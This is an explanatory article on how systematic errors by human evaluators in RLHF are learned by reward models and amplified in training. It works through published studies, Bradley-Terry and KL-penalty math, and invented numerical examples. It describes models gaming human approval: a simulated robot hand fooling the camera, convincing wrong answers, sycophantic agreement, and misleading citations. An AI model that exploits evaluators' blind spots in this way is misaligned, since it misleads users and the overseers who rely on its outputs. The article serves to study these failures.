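# Systematic human evaluator errors that human-derived gold labels cannot reveal

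## Correctness, human approval and the reward used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate outputs, developers fit an automatic score to those judgements, and training adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a clear summary. Its weakness is that people approve some wrong outputs. When they do so systematically, training on their approval can produce more wrong outputs of the same kind, and an experimenter who takes the "true" answers from similar people will record the change as an improvement.

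In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled learning from human preferences up to modern neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the work in full, and OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes an early case of evaluator error. The researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and human evaluators judged its performance from one camera angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators even though the hand held nothing.

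More judgements from that camera would not have helped, because every evaluator would have seen the same misleading picture. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this point in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a person sees only an observation, forms a belief about the underlying state of the world, and judges by how good that state would be on average. Even with infinitely many comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best under that belief, which may not be the best behaviour. OpenAI addressed the problem with the hand by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

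The hand is an extreme case. Leon Lang's blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives three reasons why evaluators go wrong: they may lack expertise, lack time, or have an incomplete view, which even unlimited time and expertise may not overcome. With written answers, the problem is often a lack of expertise or time, and the evaluator misses the error even though everything needed to spot it may be on the page.

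### How RLHF works, step by step

The standard training method for language models dates from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They took GPT-3, a model that continues text, and fine-tuned it on contractor-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts, to get a starting model that responds to instructions.

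The starting model then generated several answers to each of many prompts, and about 40 contractors judged them. A contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons are popular because people make them more consistently than they assign scores. They can also be quick to make, and in the 2017 experiments contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long.

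Next comes the reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

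The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and three points 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts the chance of winning. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula, which does not take into account whether an answer is right.

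Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves earlier skills, Ouyang and colleagues maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows when the model puts far more weight on an answer than it did at the start, and β sets how much that costs. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, meaning continued optimisation of an imperfect reward past the point at which the true reward stops rising. But the penalty measures distance only. A move towards a correct answer costs as much as an equally large move towards a persuasive wrong one.

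*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of this stage of training, alongside newer methods, notably reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use verifiable rewards where they can check an answer automatically, as in much of mathematics and programming. Learned preferences remain the main tool for qualities that are hard to quantify, and Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

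### Four quantities that can disagree

Correctness (R*) is whether an output is actually right, determined without relying on the evaluator under study. Human approval (R_human) is whether a given evaluator, with given time and knowledge, judges the output to be right or better than an alternative. The training reward (R_train) is the automatic score that training raises, usually the reward model's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish these three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to test whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct. Running a test adds a fourth quantity, the gold label or gold reward (R_gold), which is whatever the experimenter treats as the truth. It is human-derived when it comes from people's judgements or from a model fitted to them.

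Correctness, human approval and the reward used in training can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked how many days the year 1900 had. In the Gregorian calendar the answer is 365, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The evaluator has a few seconds and remembers only that leap years are divisible by four. The reward model has learned from many evaluators like this one, and the experimenter sets the gold label by a majority vote of five more.

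| Answer | Correctness | Human approval | Training reward | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "366, since 1900 divides by four" | Wrong | Approves | High | Right |
| "356, since it was a leap year" | Wrong | Approves, misreading 356 as 366 | Low | Wrong |
| A long history of the calendar that never gives a number | Wrong | Rejects | High | Wrong |
| "365, an ordinary year" | Right | Rejects | Low | Wrong |

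The answer 366 is incorrect, but human approval, the gold label and the training reward all favor it. With 356, a single evaluator makes a mistake that the panel and the reward model do not, so human approval differs from both the gold label and the training reward. Only the reward model wrongly favors the calendar history, because it has learned that longer answers tend to be preferred. Lambert lists this length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. An experimenter who compared the training reward with the gold label would catch the error on the calendar history but would accept 366 as correct, because the two agree on it.

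### Random and systematic error

The misread digit is a random error: it varies independently between evaluators or occasions, and it shrinks when an experimenter averages many judgements. The leap-year mistake is systematic. It recurs in the same direction on the same kind of output, and averaging leaves it in place. One can write an evaluator's score for an output as

score = correctness + b + e

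where e is the random part, which differs from one evaluator to the next and averages zero, and b is the part that evaluators share. Across n evaluators the typical size of the averaged random part falls in proportion to 1/√n. The shared part stays at b however large n becomes.

Majority votes behave similarly. If each of five evaluators has an independent 20% chance of misreading 356, the majority accepts it about 6% of the time. But if 70% of the population believes the rule of four, a panel of five accepts 366 by majority about 84% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost always does. Adding evaluators from the same population makes the panel more likely to accept the wrong answer.

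Random and systematic human errors affect the reward model differently. If 80% of people choose the right answer in a comparison and the rest make random mistakes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score puts the right answer ahead by about 1.4 points. The random mistakes narrow the gap but don't reverse it. If 70% prefer the wrong answer, 366, to the right one, 365, the best-fitting score puts the wrong answer ahead by about 0.85. Collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

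Developers have long allowed for random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Systematic error is harder to model because developers must first know what it is. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a randomly noisy judge and no information about the judge's systematic bias. The paper acknowledges that this can lead to poor inferences about the judge's preferences.

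Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence about systematic errors, because evaluators who share a mistaken belief, such as the rule of four, also agree with one another. The contractors who supplied Ouyang and colleagues with training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed about 77% of the time. Those rates give some idea of how much judgements vary through slips and honest differences of taste.

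### The evaluator false positive rate

When each output is either right or wrong and an evaluator accepts or rejects it, there are four possible results. The counts below are for an imaginary evaluator who has judged 100 answers, 60 of which are correct.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 54 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) |
| Evaluator rejects | 6 (false negatives) | 24 (true negatives) |

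The evaluator false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. It differs from the overall error rate, which also counts the six right answers that the evaluator rejected and is 22%, and from the share of false positives among all outputs, which is 16%. Lang's post derives this last share from the formal model's "overestimation error", the amount by which an output looks better than it is. Dividing the share by the proportion of outputs that are wrong gives the false positive rate.

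Human approval in this example is 70%, since the evaluator accepted 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Suppose it rises to 82% after a round of training. The model may have improved. If the evaluator's error rates are unchanged, 82% approval means that 84% of answers are right. It is equally possible that 60% of answers are right, as before, and that the false positive rate has risen from 40% to 70% because the wrong answers have become more convincing. Approval is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to sort the answers into the two columns of the table, using a measure of correctness that did not come from the evaluator.

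### Why researchers build testbeds

In ordinary RLHF, nobody has the true reward for every output, which is why human judgements are needed. Researchers who want to study what goes wrong therefore work in a testbed, where one reward is declared to be the true one. They train a system on an imperfect reward and track the true reward alongside it. The training reward alone is little help in deciding when to stop, because training is designed to raise it.

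In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and a set of simulated robotics tasks, where a program computes the score, or true reward. They hid this score from the agents, trained them only on people's comparisons of short clips, and then plotted the scores they reached. They also repeated the training with an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, which let them separate the faults of human judgement from those of the learning method. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the game Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

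Another result involved no human error, because the comparisons came from the artificial judge. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered in Pong. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they repeated the same volley endlessly. The game's score showed that this was poor play.

Few language tasks have a built-in score, and using people to supply the true reward is expensive because an experimenter needs many labels at each of many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. That model came from the InstructGPT project and was trained on its contractors' rankings, so its gold labels, unlike an Atari score, are derived from human judgments.

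## The errors that hurried and non-expert evaluators share

Checking an answer usually takes longer than reading it. A reader can tell in seconds whether a paragraph is fluent, confident and detailed, but has to look up its claims to learn whether they are true, and has to run a program to learn whether it works. Evaluators who are short of time therefore judge partly by what they can see at once. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) start from this argument in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, and their own pay rates show how little time evaluators can have. They paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check two answers for a list of errors, and told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes for both answers.

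Judging an answer by its visible features is reasonable, because people who know a subject often write about it fluently and in detail. It fails when a false answer has those features. Evaluators read the same words and have mostly learned the same associations, so the same answers tend to mislead them. The features researchers have measured include assertive tone, length, fluency, apparent completeness, agreement with the user, citations and formatting, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

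### Assertive tone

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, one group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

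The researchers also included answers to the wrong prompt. These answers were off topic, but their facts were no less accurate, and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these answers down for factual errors. A bad first impression apparently affected how they judged facts, so a good impression might hide errors.

The second experiment tested that possibility. The researchers used system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's request, to change how five language models wrote. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to be cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for complex, technical language or for short, simple words. The crowdworkers saw only the resulting 1,500 answers. Because a system prompt might change the number of real errors as well as the tone, the three authors carefully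 annotated a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| System prompt | Crowdworkers | Authors | Least share of wrong answers that crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |
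| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and gives a lower bound on the evaluator false positive rate. Even if every answer the crowdworkers flagged really was wrong, they must have accepted at least this share of the wrong answers, provided that the authors' labels are right and their subset is typical. The crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate of the five sets and the cautious answers the least, whereas the authors found the cautious answers the most accurate and the assertive ones close to the bottom.

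Complexity had less effect on judgements of fact, but it affected judgements of repetition. Crowdworkers marked 3.2% of the answers in complex language as repetitive, while the authors marked 15.2%.

The authors concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They were not specialists in every topic, they knew what they expected to find, and they could tell which answers were assertive. But if they were only stricter than the crowdworkers overall, the gap between the two groups should be similar for all answers, and it grows from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. Bias could explain that growth only if the authors were especially strict with assertive text.

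The samples are also small. If the 300 examples were split evenly, each condition had about 60, so a single answer moves the authors' rate by nearly two points. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers, too few to conclude that an assertive prompt makes a model less accurate. The 22-point gap between crowdworkers and authors is harder to dismiss. However, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so workers may have found them easier to check, regardless of tone.

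Responses rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings. When one group rated assertiveness and another rated overall quality, the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or good answers simply come across as more assertive. The raters were also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, which adds to the doubt because people are likely to think well of a response that persuades them. The table is better evidence that tone misleads people, because it compares their judgements with someone else's check of the facts.

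### Length and fluency

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they did not need a second opinion on the facts. They took 40 general questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. Each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and corrected any that did not follow the plan. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

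The 377 crowdworkers who compared the answers in pairs all had strong records on Amazon's crowdwork platform. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people the researchers call experts judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The results are Elo ratings, which start at 1,000. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

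| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The long correct answer has an expected score of 83% against the long answer with major errors when experts judge, but only 59% when crowdworkers do. Carelessness could explain that difference, but not why the crowdworkers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one. Their ratings imply an expected score of 58% for the long answer in that comparison, whereas the experts' ratings favor the short correct answer, with an expected score of 69%.

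The evidence on fluency is weaker. Crowdworkers rated the ungrammatical but correct answer about level with the answer full of major errors, while experts rated it more than 200 points higher. The crowdworkers may have penalised bad grammar as heavily as false claims, or they may have noticed few mistakes of any kind. The second explanation fits the finding that both groups had trouble recognising spelling and grammar mistakes when Wu and Aji asked them to judge language separately. Crowdworkers also barely distinguished between the short answers when asked to judge accuracy separately, giving the correct version 963 and the version with major errors 955.

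"Expert" here means someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which qualifies them to read English more than to judge the subject of the question. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. They also rated the short correct answer about level with a long answer containing several minor errors, at 1029 and 1024. Using better readers who took more time reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

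The preference for longer answers has persisted beyond the models of 2023. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature, reports the weight of length in a Bradley-Terry model of the votes on several such sites. The weight is 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a general site for comparing chatbots, 0.33 on Search Arena, where the models search the web, and 0.141 on SciArena itself. It varies a good deal with the setting, but these figures do not show how often length misled anyone, since a longer answer may be more useful.

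### Answers that look complete

Programmers can run code, which may help them catch errors that other readers miss. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer sentence by sentence against the forum's accepted answer, official documentation and other sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

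Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, each had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could search the web and run the code, but they could not look up the same question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Every participant tested part of at least one answer. On average, they got through about five questions and spent roughly two minutes on each answer.

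They failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in most comparisons and ChatGPT's in about 35%, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Since 63% of all the ChatGPT answers in the set were wrong, their preference for a ChatGPT answer did not indicate that it was correct.

In interviews, seven participants said that logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations had led them to believe wrong answers, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they overlooked an error, though with twelve people and self-reported familiarity, the study could easily have missed one. The kinds of errors may also explain why participants overlooked them. Only 2% of the errors in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which a computer reports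 immediately, while 48% were logic errors, which a reader finds only by working out what the code should do. Participants were especially likely to miss errors when checking meant running the code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its 52% error rate is not evidence of how often current systems make mistakes. The finding about readers may still hold, but the 39% figure may not. If a model makes fewer mistakes, the ones that remain may be the hardest to see.

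### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in human judgements. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more authoritative. They then estimated how each feature changed the chance that people chose an answer. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, but people also favoured truthful answers.

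That analysis cannot separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "coronavirus was caused by 5G" to mistakes about probability. For each one, they had a model write a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the mistake. They selected the sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two answers without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human choices, and it scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

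Two features of this experiment limit what it can show about agreement. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the mistaken belief, so the test measures how well they resisted a convincing argument, without any flattery of their own views. The hardest group also includes debatable claims, such as that learning music boosts thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. A crowdworker who chose the "sycophantic" answer on one of those was not clearly wrong, which may explain part of the decline on the hardest misconceptions.

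Newer work finds a smaller effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with language-model judges on answers altered to be more sycophantic. People chose the altered version about half the time, while the models chose it about 75–85% of the time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. People do not seem to reward agreement indiscriminately. The risk is greatest when the user is mistaken and the evaluator doesn't know enough to notice.

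### Citations and formatting

Evaluators often give an answer credit for its citations without checking that they support its claims. *Search Arena* (2025) sorted citations by whether they supported the claim they accompanied, and estimated the weight of each type in users' votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation helped an answer nearly as much as a supporting one. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, which means that users did not reliably penalise them.

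People behave differently on questions about scientific literature. In the votes on *SciArena*, supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, and irrelevant ones counted against an answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and marked an answer down when its citations did not match its reference list. This is probably because people with research questions know the literature or have a reason to open the sources, though none of these comparisons tested that directly. Readers can also spot a mismatch with the reference list without opening any source.

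*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of automated judges, cites earlier evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both human judges and language models.

Most of these newer figures come from votes on public platforms. They cover more recent models and far more people than the 2023 experiments, but they relate votes to features of the answers and generally don't establish whether the answers were right. The best evidence here for the share of wrong answers that people accept because of a cue still comes from the small studies with planted errors or careful second checks.

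### How these errors differ from noise

Some human ratings vary erratically for reasons other than tone or length. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello", and the model had greeted the user and offered to help.

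That was an extreme case, but inconsistency was common. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same annotator, 136 (20%) received ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical prompts, answers and models, in which the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave the annotator no basis for a preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to weigh different considerations each time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

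A model can gain little from ratings like those of the greeting, because no feature of the greeting reliably earns 100. It can gain more from an assertive tone if that tone makes evaluators less likely to notice false claims, because the effect would hold across many evaluators and claims.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is partly systematic. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the 13-point gap may be an artifact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who treats unstable ratings as random noise could end up with a reward that is too lenient about harm.

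Asking people to rate the same item twice can reveal unstable ratings, but not the errors described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect an annotator who misreads a criterion the same way every time. An annotator who overlooks the same confident falsehood every time would also pass. Agreement between annotators has the same weakness. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which texts contained factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the second, workers recruited the same way reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers themselves did, even in answers written with no special instructions.

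## How training on human approval exploits those errors

RLHF can turn an evaluator's failure to notice a false claim into a recurring model behaviour. The mistaken judgement enters the preference data, the reward model learns to score answers with similar features highly, and training then moves the language model towards producing such answers. This can happen even if no developer wants a misleading model and the model has no aims of its own.

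### From a judgement to a reward

Suppose that a confident tone doubles the odds that evaluators choose an answer, whatever its content. The Bradley-Terry formula converts odds into score differences by taking their natural logarithm, so a well-fitted reward model gives confident answers an extra 0.69 points (ln 2), whether they are true or false. Because the reward model generalises from the comparisons it was fitted to, this bonus can also spread to subjects on which no evaluator made a mistake.

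In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show when the learned reward favours agreement on prompts where the user has stated a false belief. They pair every answer that agrees with the user with every answer that corrects the mistake, and average the log-odds that people choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices and the data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. The reward therefore favours agreement when the average is positive.

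Winning most comparisons does not guarantee agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections, because log-odds give lopsided results a lot of weight. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins only 1%, agreeing answers win 54% overall but have a lower average score than the corrections.

Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Given the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, but they did not test this.

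### What the penalised objective favours

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the language model could adopt any distribution over answers, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

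The formula makes β easier to interpret. Between any two answers, training multiplies the odds by exp(difference in reward/β). A large β makes drift expensive and keeps the model close to where it started, while a β near zero lets nearly all the probability flow to the highest-scoring answer. In the invented case of the confident tone, the optimum at β = 1 doubles the odds of a confident answer over an otherwise identical cautious one. At β = 0.25 it multiplies them by 16, and at β = 0.1 by about 1,000. A mild preference among evaluators can therefore become something the model does almost every time. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

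### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers a question correctly half the time. Its other answers are either obviously wrong or convincingly wrong, and evaluators approve the convincingly wrong ones slightly more often than the correct ones. The reward is the approval rate, which assumes the reward model has learned the evaluators' habits perfectly.

| | Before training | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
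|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (approved 80% of the time) | 50% | 73% | 40% |
| Obviously wrong answers (approved 20%) | 40% | 5% | almost 0% |
| Convincingly wrong answers (approved 90%) | 10% | 22% | 60% |
| **Human approval** | 57% | 79% | 86% |
| **Evaluator false positive rate** | 34% | 76% | 90% |
| **Share of approved answers that are correct** | 70% | 74% | 38% |

Each new share in the β = 0.25 column is the starting share multiplied by exp(reward/0.25), then divided by the total of these products. The products are 12.3 for correct answers, 0.9 for obviously wrong ones and 3.7 for convincingly wrong ones.

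At β = 0.25, training has mostly removed the obviously wrong answers, and most of their probability has gone to correct ones. By β = 0.05, no obvious errors remain, so training can increase approval further only by replacing correct answers with convincing wrong ones, and correctness falls below its starting level. A developer who tracked only approval would see an improvement at both settings.

As β falls, an answer's share grows while its reward is above the current average and shrinks once the average overtakes it. Correct answers have a reward of 0.8, so correctness peaks, at about 73%, when average approval reaches 80%. This happens at β of about 0.22. Lowering β further raises approval but reduces correctness.

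The false positive rate more than doubles even at β = 0.25, where correctness is rising. Training removes the errors that evaluators catch, so the remaining errors are the ones they miss. A higher false positive rate, such as the one Wen and colleagues measured in 2024, therefore does not by itself prove that a model has become less correct.

Shapira and colleagues show that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's answers is higher for those with the trait than for those without it. In this example, the trait is wrongness. At β = 0.25, the average is 9.1 for wrong answers and 24.5 for correct ones, so wrong answers become rarer. At β = 0.05, it is about 13.1 million for wrong answers and 8.9 million for correct ones, so wrong answers become more common. The ordinary average reward does not predict this reversal, because it is 0.34 for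 wrong answers and 0.80 for correct ones at both settings. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and at β = 0.05 the convincing fifth of the wrong answers determines the result.

The reversal can also go the other way. In a case constructed by Shapira and colleagues, weak optimisation increases agreement with the user, but strong optimisation reduces it because a few responses that correct the user score extremely well. The effect of light training therefore does not reliably predict the effect of heavy training.

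### When convincing wrong answers win

Training can raise the probability of a convincing wrong answer only if that probability starts above zero, because the formula multiplies it. If the convincing wrong answers in the example started at 0.1% rather than 10%, with obvious errors making up the difference, they would reach only about 1.5% at β = 0.05, and more than 98% of answers would be correct.

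Under strong optimisation, convincing wrong answers also persist only if evaluators approve them at least as often as correct answers. If evaluators approved the convincing wrong answers 70% of the time instead of 90%, correctness at β = 0.05 would be 97%. If they approved both kinds 80% of the time, training would keep the original ratio of five correct answers to one convincing wrong answer. Correctness would still rise to 83% because the obvious errors would disappear, but the other 17% of answers would all be convincing errors.

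A convincing wrong answer has an advantage over a correct one if the model needs to change less to produce it reliably, though training can favor the wrong answer without this advantage. In the worked example, the correct answer had the advantage because it started at 50% and the convincing wrong one at 10%. Correctness therefore rose at first, and convincing errors took over only when β was small enough for their higher approval to outweigh the extra drift.

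On a hard question the effect may be reversed, with stronger optimisation producing more correct answers. Suppose the starting model is correct 5% of the time, convincingly wrong 30% and obviously wrong 65%. Suppose the evaluators are also better than before, approving correct answers 90% of the time and convincing wrong ones 80%. At β = 0.25, approval rises from 42% to 74%, but correctness rises only from 5% to 17%, while convincing wrong answers grow from 30% to 69%. Most of the added approval goes to wrong answers, even though the evaluators prefer correct ones. Stronger optimisation, at β = 0.05, raises correctness to 55%, because the evaluators' small preference for correct answers then outweighs the fact that convincing wrong answers were more common at the start.

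Training on approval therefore raises correctness in many ordinary situations, including when evaluators approve correct answers more often than any wrong answer the model can produce. Correctness also rises at first when some wrong answers win more approval than correct ones, provided most of the model's errors are obvious and the drift penalty stops training before the convincing errors become common.

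Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, favour supporting the user over accuracy. They took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an objection, and had language models write 128 answers to each. Half the answers were written under an instruction to support the user, and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher score on average.

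The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Larger samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic when the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic when they favoured correction.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as a sample prompt that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

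They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, which is a penalty on the reward for answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. In the three-answer example with β = 0.05, a similar penalty of only 0.02 on every wrong answer would keep correctness at its original 50%. But knowing which answers to penalise is difficult, because it requires a judgement of correctness that does not share the evaluators' error.

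### How the path of training matters

The exponential formula describes where training would end if nothing got in its way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how it gets there. They analyse policy gradient, the family of algorithms that developers usually use for this step, which raises the average reward through many small adjustments. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a weight that determines its probability, and the weight changes at the rate

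π(y) × [ r(y) − average reward ]

Training makes an output more likely if its reward is above the current average, and does so faster if the model already produces it often. A common, fairly good output can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Once the model produces the fairly good output almost every time, further training changes the model very little. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck there for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

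They use this result to sort reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the bad output |
| A bad output scores above average but below the best, and starts out more common than the best | Harmful: training can stall at the bad output |
| An output has the wrong score, but the score is below the starting average | Usually benign, unless the output is the best one |
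| An output that the starting model almost never produces has the wrong score | Benign, though the guarantee weakens as training goes on |
| A mediocre output that starts out more common than the best one scores too low | Can be beneficial: training no longer stalls there |

Training can stall on a convincing wrong answer even if evaluators approve it less often than the correct one, provided that it earns an above-average score and the model already produces it much more often than the correct one. The last row of the table implies that evaluators who are too harsh on half-right answers may sometimes help by keeping training from stalling on them.

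Shang and colleagues observed something similar when a program checked the outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

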